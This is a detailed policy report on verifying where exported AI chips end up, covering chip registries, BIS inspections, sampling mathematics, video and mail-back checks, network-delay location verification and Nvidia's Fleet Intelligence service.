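The German chip maker Infineon offers a small-scale comparison. Erik Wood, who runs product security there, told Semiconductor Engineering that in 2020 the company studied doing its final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms, which would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. Infineon instead puts a key in each device at the factory, so a customer can confirm the device's origin without seeing its paper trail. The key can't show whether the customer was supposed to have the device, so a registry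 is still needed to record the rightful owner.

A chip's keys can also remain usable after the chip is retired. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warns that someone who extracted the identifiers from a decommissioned chip could in theory give its identity to another chip. The registry should therefore reject any reply that uses the identity of a chip listed as scrapped.

### Chips sold before the registry

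A registry that opened tomorrow would initially be missing the many chips that sellers have already shipped. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that developers could combine these older, unregistered chips with registered ones to exceed a legal limit on computing power without the regulator noticing.

Old sales records could fill part of the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of records from chip makers, server makers and distributors, then comparing them with what owners declare. This would identify the first buyers fairly well but help much less with chips that small resellers have since sold on.

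Transfer records are worthwhile mainly because they give later checks something to compare their results with. An inspector who counts 940 chips in a building learns little without knowing how many should be there. Measuring a chip's location is also of limited use unless someone has declared where it belongs.

Congress may give BIS the authority to build a registry. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's current location and end user, and require licence holders to supply the data, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists it as one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's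 chairman backed adding a set of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### A thousand serial numbers

Suppose the Malaysian consignment goes into such a registry. The exporter lists 1,000 serial numbers, the buyer's warehouse confirms all 1,000, and the operator then registers 940 at the declared site. Software comparing the lists would immediately identify the other 60. An auditor who checked the documents for 20 chips chosen at random would have about a 29 percent chance of missing all 60.

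If the warehouse receipt is true, the 60 chips went missing from the record after they reached Malaysia. BIS would know which company to ask about which chips, but not whether anyone had diverted them. They might be in the warehouse waiting for power or rack space, the operator might have put them in another of its buildings, or someone might have uploaded an incomplete list. Breakdowns would explain only a few. At the replacement rate from Illinois, 1,000 chips would need four or five replacements a year, although that rate comes from one fleet and new hardware may fail more often at first.

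The pattern of missing numbers would help show why they were missing. If 56 of them belonged to seven complete servers, somebody probably moved those servers. If they were scattered among the 125 servers, repairs or clerical errors would be more likely, since pulling single chips out of working servers is a slow way to steal them.

The 940 matching entries could also be false, because they rest only on the operator's declaration. A smuggler who had sold the whole consignment would probably register all 1,000 chips, so the missing 60 may mean that the operator is honest but keeps poor records. The registry makes false entries easier to detect because each one lists a specific chip and building, so someone can visit the building and check whether the chip is there.

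### Who answers for a resold chip

Even if BIS confirmed that the 60 chips were in China, it might struggle to hold anyone responsible. The server maker is liable only if it knew that the buyer meant to divert them, and a foreign reseller may be beyond the reach of US enforcement.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that makes the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. In the example, this would be the Malaysian buyer, whose warehouse signed for all 1,000 chips. Each company would then have a reason to record its sales promptly and make sure the next company took delivery. The weakness is that the latest holder may be a shell company with no assets. Keeping the previous seller partly responsible until the chips appeared at the declared site would help, but honest resellers would object to answering for customers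 they don't control.

The Chip Security Act is milder. A text of the bill published by the House Select Committee on China would require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtain "credible information" that a chip is somewhere other than the approved location, has gone to another user, or has been tampered with. BIS would then receive information that sellers can now keep to themselves. But the duty begins only once a seller has the information, so it gives sellers little reason to look for it.

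The November rule closed one route for resellers. The EAR's "de minimis" exemption normally covers foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster explain that resellers can't use it for the new data-centre control if they know of a forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. This might persuade some governments to make their resellers' records available for inspection.

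### Before the chip is switched on

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place that exchanges timed messages with chips to estimate how far away they are. A packed chip cannot reply because it has no power or network connection. The period without replies between export and installation can last much longer than the journey, since chips may wait months for a data centre to be finished. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November would all have been unable to reply. A missing reply cannot distinguish a chip in a crate in Malaysia from one running in China with its connection to the landmark server blocked.

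A deadline would make a chip's failure to respond more informative. For example, the registry could require every chip to respond from its declared site within 90 days of the warehouse receipt, and list it as missing if it didn't, unless the owner explained the delay. A shorter deadline would give smugglers less time, but it would also flag more chips belonging to honest operators whose buildings were late. Ninety days is enough time to move a crate to China, so if BIS has doubts about a consignment before the deadline, someone has to go to the warehouse and open the boxes.

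## Installation: inspections, video and the return of sampled chips

BIS already checks exported goods after they arrive, through visits it calls post-shipment verifications. The procedure is the same for a server as for a machine tool. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes it. BIS specialists use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as intended. Afterwards the specialist proposes one of three ratings: "favorable" if everything is in order, "unfavorable" if there are signs of diversion or another violation, and "unverified" if the officer couldn't finish the check, for instance because the buyer wouldn't cooperate.

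A visit is the most direct way to confirm that chips reached the declared data centre. Avellar and Grunewald also describe three ways to check from a distance, and rate all four by how hard they are to evade:

| Method | Who carries it out | Access needed | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | BIS or an accredited auditor | Invasive: inspectors enter the building and see its records | High |
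| Fixed cameras | BIS or an accredited auditor watches; the operator hosts the cameras | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up | Medium |
| Live video walkthrough | BIS or an accredited auditor gives directions; the operator's staff carry the camera | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Return of sampled chips | BIS or an accredited auditor picks the chips; the operator ships them to a US post | Relatively invasive | High |

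### Inside the building

Suppose BIS wants to visit the Malaysian data centre that registered 940 of the 1,000 chips on the exporter's list. Before the visit, the operator sends in the export licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also names the people who will accompany the inspectors and supplies their credentials.

During the visit, the inspectors compare the number of chips with BIS's records, read the serial numbers of a random sample and check them against the operator's inventory database. They photograph the equipment with a camera that records the time and place, and take screenshots of the database. Their report lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations. BIS can use the report to plan another visit or to decide whether to renew a licence.

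Avellar and Grunewald note that a visit can be useful even without a full list of what should be there. An inspector may know only that a company has bought a very large number of chips, but if its building couldn't hold that many, something is probably wrong.

Inspections can be scheduled or unannounced. An unannounced visit gives a dishonest operator less time to prepare, though the host government may have to consent to either kind. Both show only what is in the building on the day of the visit, and the operator can move the chips the next day. Visits also take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would save them for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has turned up something odd.

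### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't read every serial number in a building with 50,000 chips, and they don't need to. If a share f of the stock is missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − f. All the chips in a random sample of n are present with probability (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, inspectors who sample 59 will find at least one missing 95 percent of the time. If 1 percent are missing, they need to sample 299 for the same confidence. As a rule of thumb, the sample size has to be about three divided by the missing share.

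The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is large, so a sample of 59 chips works as well for a stock of 100,000 as for one of 10,000. For a small stock, the formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. If 10 chips were missing from a stock of 1,000, a sample of about 260 would be enough.

A small sample will therefore usually catch an operator who has sold much of its stock, but it can easily miss a smaller sale. If a smuggler took 1 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site, or 1,000 chips, an inspector who checked 59 would miss the theft 55 percent of the time. Even that sample would take about ten hours to check at ten minutes per chip.

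The formula works only if every chip on the list is equally likely to be in the sample. If the inspectors always check the racks nearest the door, an operator who notices this can keep real chips there and sell the rest, and the inspectors will find nothing missing however many they check. If the operator chooses the sample, it will choose chips it still has. The inspectors should therefore draw serial numbers from the registry or the exporter's list and then ask to see those chips. If they instead walk along the racks and check the chips they find against the list, they will learn nothing about the absent ones. They should also reveal the numbers as late as possible, or the operator could bring back just those chips for the inspection.

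A smuggler is more likely to take whole servers than single chips, so the eight chips in a server tend to be present or absent together. Inspectors who save time by opening eight servers and checking all 64 chips have in effect made only eight independent checks. If 5 percent of the servers are missing, they have a 34 percent chance of noticing. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers would give them a much better chance.

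If the operator says that a missing chip is away for repair, it should be able to produce a record of the repair. The inspectors can then sample more chips to check whether others are missing.

### Testing what is in the rack

All of this assumes that inspectors can recognise a gap. In the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, US prosecutors allege that three men staged non-working replicas of servers to deceive inspectors (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The defendants are presumed innocent, and Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant.

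Avellar and Grunewald draw several safeguards from the case. Inspectors should check the credentials of the people who meet them against those the company submitted in advance. They should examine labels and serial numbers for signs of tampering, and test whether the equipment runs. For stronger evidence, they can run attestation, which uses a powered-on chip's secret key. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number and using attestation to confirm.

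An inspector has to be sure that the reply comes from the chip in the rack and not from the real one elsewhere on the network. The simplest way is probably to disconnect the server from the outside network, then run the test through the inspector's own computer. That is easy enough in a data centre, but a warehouse may not have enough power to run a large server.

Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

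Improving the test can help more than checking more chips. Suppose 5 percent of the chips are replicas. Inspectors who check 59 chips have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one replica if their test always detects them, but only a 78 percent chance if it misses each one half the time. They would then have to check 119 chips to get back to 95 percent, and no sample would be large enough if the test never detected replicas.

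### BIS's inspectors abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 overseas checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of all the checks.

There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If the number was about the same all year, they averaged around 135 checks each, or more than two a week. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, so AI chips can have taken up only part of the officers' time.

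BIS had increased its overseas enforcement officials to 25 by July 2026, and Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to fund 65. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the 40 additional officials as export control officers who would strengthen end-use monitoring. At the 2025 rate per officer, 65 officers could make nearly 8,800 checks a year.

BIS's enforcement staff, who follow up the checks, are also short of time. Kessler told Congress that they had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The request would more than double the unit, from 299 positions to 669. BIS as a whole had grown slowly until recently. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 403 funded positions there in 2013 and 585 in 2024.

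The inspector general's audit suggests that more visits won't help much unless BIS also manages them better. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check, or roughly one in 14,600, although the total appears to include every kind of export, most of which need no inspection. More worryingly, the auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Those 23 covered goods worth only $1.75 million in total, about the price of seven eight-chip AI servers.

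The other 76 had stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In most of these cases an officer had done the check, but the specialist had not finished rating it and sending it to a supervisor. As a result, BIS had not put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on its watch list, and had not opened preliminary investigations in five cases where its guidance called for them. Managers learned about the overdue checks from the auditors. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, the case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to look through the entries one at a time. BIS accepted the recommendations and has since acted on the 13 parties.

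Finding an empty rack achieves little if nobody acts on the finding for a year. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full budget request would give BIS enough resources, so they want accredited auditors to do some of the visits. Auditors could add capacity faster than embassies can, but BIS would still have to read their reports and act on them.

### Fixed cameras

Inspectors can use cameras to watch a building between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts cameras in housings that reveal any tampering, so it can monitor nuclear material without keeping an inspector on site. In Iraq, a United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that nobody was using the stands for prohibited work.

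Avellar and Grunewald propose that a video inspection of a data centre begin with the same documents as a visit. The operator would then install cameras, each within view of at least one other, so that anyone who covered or moved one would be recorded by another. Each camera would mark its video with the time and location, and a cryptographic certificate in its hardware would let the auditor confirm which camera recorded the video. On a scheduled day, BIS or the auditor would connect through a secure platform and inspect the racks, while the operator supplied images from its management software. The inspection would end, like a visit, with photographs and a report.

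Finding suitable cameras may take some work. The IAEA's models are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald identified one commercial camera that stores certificates in secure hardware, but found nothing to confirm that it also records the time and location in its video.

A camera in the aisle can show whether a server is in its rack, but not which chips are inside. Cameras are most useful once an on-site inspection has established what each server contains and the main concern is whether anything has been removed. Footage can also help after the fact. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded preparations for one of the allegedly staged inspections in the Super Micro case. Footage can only deter people, however, if someone independent might watch it.

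An operator could replace the live feed with synthetic video, generated in real time, that shows full racks in a half-empty room. The certificate makes it harder to swap the feed after it leaves the camera. It can't show that the scene in front of the lens is real, because a genuine camera will also sign footage of a screen or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor control an encrypted stream and ask staff to perform unscripted actions during the session.

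They also suggest borrowing another nuclear safeguard, the Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking, which combines video cameras with laser scanners that detect anything crossing a boundary around the guarded items. To remove a server unnoticed, someone would have to fake both the video and the laser readings and keep them consistent.

The curtain would probably raise far more alarms in a data centre than in a nuclear store, where little is supposed to move. Hoffman and Smith (2026), drawing on their experience at Nvidia, write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that in a fleet of over 10,000 chips, even a 0.01 percent failure rate means a failure every day. Engineers fix many faults without touching the hardware, but others require someone to go to the rack. The auditor would have to match each alarm with a repair record, and a smuggler could hide a theft among the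 repairs.

### A walkthrough on the auditor's instructions

If fixed cameras aren't practical, or another check has raised a doubt, an auditor can ask the operator's staff to carry a camera through the building. They show the outside first, then the server rooms, the rack labels and the serial numbers. The auditor decides where they go and can get a closer look than a fixed camera allows by telling them to open a particular server or find a random sample of chips.

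The auditor also gives unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or turning to a certain rack, to show that the video is live. The company supplies the camera, which must meet BIS's specifications and attach signed timestamps and location data. Afterwards the auditor compares the number of racks, the layout and the serial numbers with the export documents and inventory records.

Unexpected instructions protect well against a recording but less well against generated video, and that protection will weaken as real-time generation improves. They also don't establish where the building is. A genuine live tour of a data centre in China could look much like a tour of one in Malaysia, so the auditor depends on exterior shots and on location data from equipment the operator controls.

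Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown are less favourable to video than Avellar and Grunewald. According to Tavenner, they asked whether each tracking method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing a chip's replies over a network met all four criteria, and video fell short on security. The two teams may differ little in practice, since a "medium" rating already means that a sophisticated actor could get round the check. Video seems good enough for routine checks on operators with something to lose, but too weak to clear an operator that BIS already suspects.

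### Sending chips back

BIS could have owners send in a sample of their chips instead of inspecting them on site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS or an auditor would draw serial numbers at random from a chip registry and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. Owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them. Staff at the receiving office would check each chip's identity against the export and inventory records and send it back. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

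The short deadline makes the request a test of location, since a chip deep inside China would be hard to remove, export and deliver in time. It would still be possible, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. Having a courier working for BIS collect the chip from the declared building would be safer still.

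The two research teams disagree more sharply here. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests "high", while Feldgoise and his colleagues judged that mail-in inspections, like video, fell short on security. They may have different smugglers in mind. A broker who has sold a chip to a stranger in Shenzhen will struggle to get it back within a few days, but a company that moved chips to its own parent's data centre in China still controls them and could fly one out. The "high" rating looks right for brokers but rather generous for the other two kinds of adversary.

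Avellar and Grunewald argue that requests to return sampled chips would be little trouble for owners, who already replace faulty chips. They cite the Illinois supercomputing centre, which replaces about 0.45 percent of its chips a year, and expect returns to add only a small fraction to these replacements.

How much return requests add to normal replacements depends on the size of the fleet. At a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450, and 59 return requests would add an eighth. An operator with 1,000 chips would replace four or five, so 59 requests would multiply its swaps by 14. BIS could avoid this by drawing one sample from a whole country. If Malaysia had 200,000 registered chips, 299 requests would add about a third to the 900 normal replacements, and a 1,000-chip operator would typically receive one or two. If that operator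 had sold its entire stock, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one request would be for a chip it no longer had. However, this method would usually miss a small theft from a small operator.

Removing a chip also interrupts the other chips in its server. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied the same Illinois supercomputer in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* and found that its engineers reset a whole server even when only one chip has failed. Waiting for running jobs to finish, doing the maintenance and restarting the server can take up to 48 hours. The servers were otherwise out of action for an average of seven minutes a day, or about 43 hours a year. In a bad case, one return request could keep a server out of use for as long as all its normal faults in a year.

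BIS could reduce the disruption by keeping a reserve of chips to lend while the originals are away, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. The operator would then have to open the server twice, unless BIS let it keep the substitute and updated the registry.

The US posts would also need secure storage, a standard procedure for receiving chips, and staff who can spot a replica or a serial number that belongs to another chip. They would presumably need compatible equipment to power up the chips for attestation. An embassy could test a chip more thoroughly than an inspector in a crowded server room, but few embassies have staff who know how to do this.

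For these reasons Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for these and other countries in November. BIS could make returning chips on request a condition of the licence, and collect the serial numbers at the same time, without waiting for a worldwide registry. American-owned data centres in those countries don't need the licences, so BIS would have to find another way to include them.

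## Use: measuring where a running chip is

Once a chip is running and connected to a network, a computer elsewhere can check roughly where it is by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. This is called delay-based or ping-based location verification. No inspector has to travel and no chip has to leave its server, so the check can cover every connected chip every day.

The method comes from research on cloud storage, where customers wanted to know whether a provider had quietly moved their data to a cheaper country. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied it to AI chips. An unsigned design paper with the same title adds many practical details. Most of the older research assumed an opponent who wanted to save money and was afraid of getting caught, but chip smugglers may try harder to avoid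 detection.

### Challenge and reply

The check combines attestation with a time measurement. For attestation, the chip signs a message with its secret key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each key, so a server can confirm the signature without learning the key. The signature proves that the message came from that chip only if nobody else has the key.

Landmark servers, the trusted computers at known places, do the timing. In outline, a check goes like this:

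1. The owner sets its firewall to let the chip exchange messages with the landmark, and the two open an encrypted connection.
2. The landmark sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts its clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
5. It repeats the measurement, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
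6. Other landmarks near the chip's declared location do the same.

The challenge has to be new and unpredictable. Otherwise someone could prepare the answer in advance, and the timing would not show how far away the chip is. The landmark keeps the shortest time because network traffic can only slow a message down, so the fastest reply is the least distorted.

Most AI chips can't run this exchange alone, so an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server handles the messages. The CPU should only pass on what the AI chip has signed. If the CPU held a copy of the signing key, the landmark would measure the distance to the CPU, wherever the AI chip was. Some newer products put both processors in one unit, which limits how far apart they can be.

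None of this needs new hardware on recent chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that he didn't think the necessary firmware update would be much work for Nvidia.

### The distance bound

Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so the travel time covers the distance twice:

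distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − minimum processing time) ÷ 2

The minimum processing time is the least time in which the chip could receive the challenge, sign it and send the answer. Each millisecond of the round trip beyond that allows a distance of about 100 km in fibre, or 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. The resulting distance is a maximum, and the chip may be much closer, because detours and queues on the network also take time.

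Suppose a landmark is in Singapore and the operator has declared that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. If we ignore processing time for now, a round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 km of the landmark by fibre, and within 300 km even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km away. A round trip to Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or about 13 at vacuum speed, so the chip is not there.

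The assumed signal speed matters more when the reply is slower. A reply after 15 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km if the signal went by fibre, which rules out Hainan. If the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 2,250 km, and Hainan is still possible. Radio and satellite signals travel faster than signals in ordinary fibre cable, so someone with access to such a link might be able to keep a chip beyond the fibre limit and still reply in time, but no link would let them do this with the vacuum limit.

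The vacuum limit is therefore safer, but more chips that are where their owners say they are will fail to meet it. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS expected that chips fairly close to a landmark would often reply too slowly, perhaps in more than half of cases. How much this matters depends on how far the landmark is from the nearest forbidden place. The table shows how quickly a reply must arrive to rule that place out, again ignoring processing time. The distances in the last two rows come from IAPS.

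| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Time to beat, fibre | Time to beat, vacuum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | about 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | about 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A chip that is really in Johor should respond well within 13 milliseconds, so BIS could use the vacuum limit there with little risk of failing chips that are in the right place. In Gdansk, many chips that are really there would fail to respond within 0.7 milliseconds unless the landmark was very close.

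Signing may take longer than the signal's journey, which complicates the measurement. If BIS subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing and the chip needs only 3, the limit will be 200 km too small in fibre, and BIS may wrongly conclude that the chip isn't in a forbidden place. If it subtracts nothing, it can't make that mistake, but those 3 milliseconds add 300 km to the limit. Whoever runs the landmarks would need to know the fastest signing time for each model of chip. A signing time that never varies would be more useful than a short one, since the landmark could subtract all of it.

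### Slow replies

A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Hainan or from a chip in Johor with a bad connection. Internet traffic rarely takes a direct route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to the IAPS website in New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500 km.

On some routes, replies take too long to narrow down a chip's location. In IAPS's data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A signal in fibre could travel 35,600 km and back in 356 milliseconds. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes longer than 200 milliseconds doesn't rule out any location.

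An owner can also delay a chip's replies on purpose to hide its location. AI Frontiers argues that this would look suspicious, because the area where the chip could be would become enormous. That is true if nearby chips reply quickly, but the delay won't stand out in a country where many chips reply slowly without any tampering.

The sensible response is to set a fixed time limit. A chip passes if it responds within the limit and is otherwise unverified, which doesn't mean it is in China. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the odd readings persist. BIS or the operator could then ask the internet provider about the route before anyone opened an investigation.

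A change in response time can also suggest that a chip has moved. If a chip has responded in 2 milliseconds for months and then always takes 25, either it has moved or its traffic has taken a new route. To tell which, BIS could check the other chips registered in the same building. If they all slowed down at once, a network change is the most likely explanation, though the operator could have moved the whole installation. If only 64 slowed down, someone may have moved the eight servers that hold them.

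### Several landmarks

Each measurement gives a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be inside all the circles. Suppose a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Johor, gets a reply from the same chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur as well as within 200 km of Singapore. The second circle cuts off the south-eastern part of the first, which is mostly sea and Indonesian islands. Johor, Singapore and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam are still inside both.

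This is good enough to tell whether a chip has gone to China, which requires far less precision than finding a chip that could be anywhere. IAPS thinks a few landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because they are far from the restricted countries. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need more, perhaps one for each large city or its surrounding region. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could locate chips well worldwide.

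To get a more precise position, the landmarks first time messages to one another. Because the distances between them are known, these times show how far a message typically travels in a given time. The unsigned design paper recommends setting each circle's radius from a curve that lies above about 95 percent of the observed distances. The resulting circles are smaller than those based on the physical limit, but roughly one in 20 will be too small to contain the chip. With five landmarks, and assuming that their errors are independent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one circle excludes the chip's true position. The method for combining the circles therefore has to tolerate a few bad measurements.

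Published accuracy figures vary with the conditions. The unsigned paper cites studies that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. Half of the errors were larger than that median, and a smuggler would try to increase them.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses the method. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from Tech Times. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays in the network or the chip can distort the measurement.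 At that accuracy, measurements from a landmark can't reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres, or even Singapore from Johor Bahru, the capital of Johor. An operator that moved its chips across town, or across the strait, would probably still pass the location check.

### Satellites and network addresses

Two more familiar methods give far more precise answers. A phone finds its position from satellite signals, and websites guess where a visitor is from the visitor's network address. IAPS compares their typical precision as follows, grouping network addresses with nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts:

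| Method | Precision in good conditions | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | about 3 to 100 metres | Civilian signals are cheap to imitate and often don't reach the inside of a data centre |
| Network addresses, Wi-Fi and phone masts | about 50 to 500 metres | The owner can alter much of the evidence |
| Delay-based verification | about 10 to 1,000 km | Slow or indirect connections make the answer vague |

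The civilian GPS signal is unencrypted, so an ordinary receiver can't distinguish a real one from an imitation. Researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without setting off any alarms on its instruments. IAPS estimates that deceiving a GPS receiver costs around $200, a tiny fraction of the price of an AI chip. Receivers that resist false signals typically need extra antennas or other parts, which would be hard to fit on a crowded chip. Existing encrypted signals are for military use.

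Network addresses are no better for this purpose, because they show only how a computer connects to the internet. A company can easily send its traffic through another country, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), and the address will then point to that country. But the detour slows the replies, so it doesn't help the chip pass a timing test.

Both methods require the checker to trust a signal or record that the chip's owner can alter, whereas a landmark does its own timing. This is presumably why Feldgoise told Tavenner that GPS and network-based methods fell short on security.

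Satellites could help where timing is too coarse. Europe's Galileo satellites send signals with a cryptographic mark that a receiver can check. The unsigned design paper suggests using these signals at data centres near the border of a restricted country, although the operator would have to install an antenna.

### A prototype and two cost estimates

Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a rudimentary version of the timing check for H100 chips. They don't describe the test, so it is unclear how far the chips were from the landmarks or how accurate the results were. The prototype suggests that chips already on the market have the hardware the check needs. It is not evidence that the check would work against someone trying to defeat it, or across a few hundred thousand chips on ordinary commercial networks.

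Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from delays in the chip's communication with servers that Nvidia runs. The feature will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

The cost estimates differ. In 2024 IAPS expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald estimated just under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which comes to between $8 million and $38 million over three years. They credit their estimate to the same IAPS paper, so it is not an independent check on the older one.

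The gap may reflect different assumptions about the number of landmarks. If the network had 500, the newer range would be $5,000 to $25,000 a year for each, which seems reasonable for rented servers and some staff time. Even $12.5 million a year would buy only about 50 eight-chip AI servers, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Timing also cost less than inspections in CSET's simulations.

### Fleet Intelligence

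Nvidia already has a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which started as a maintenance tool. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, it was optional and customers had to install it themselves. The company said that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

The operator installs a small program on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the readings cover power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, the state of its memory and connections, errors, and software versions. The program can't change anything on the server. Nvidia publishes the program's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

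The service also runs an integrity check once a day or on request. The chip measures its own configuration and signs the result with a key that traces back to Nvidia. Another Nvidia service compares the result with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that a particular chip is running untampered firmware.

Nvidia's service gives much weaker evidence of a chip's location than of its integrity. As described here, it groups servers by the site where the operator enrolled them, with no mention of timing. If the service does nothing more to locate chips, the location it shows is only what the operator declared. A chip in Shenzhen could then pass its integrity check every day while the dashboard showed it in Johor. Nvidia may have added its timing technology by now, or may plan to, and this would make the service a far better anti-smuggling tool.

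The integrity check also does not work on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and the H200s that the United States has cleared for sale to China. It does work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The timing prototype ran on H100s, so the obstacle is probably Nvidia's software support and not the hardware. If so, Nvidia could remove it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the US that rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia now describes the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and says it covers more than 100,000 chips. Congress was then considering the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of location check compulsory. Nvidia had already begun requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring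 programme if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

A hundred thousand chips is a modest number, since Megaspeed alone imported more than that. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date, list of chips or consequence for operators that refuse.

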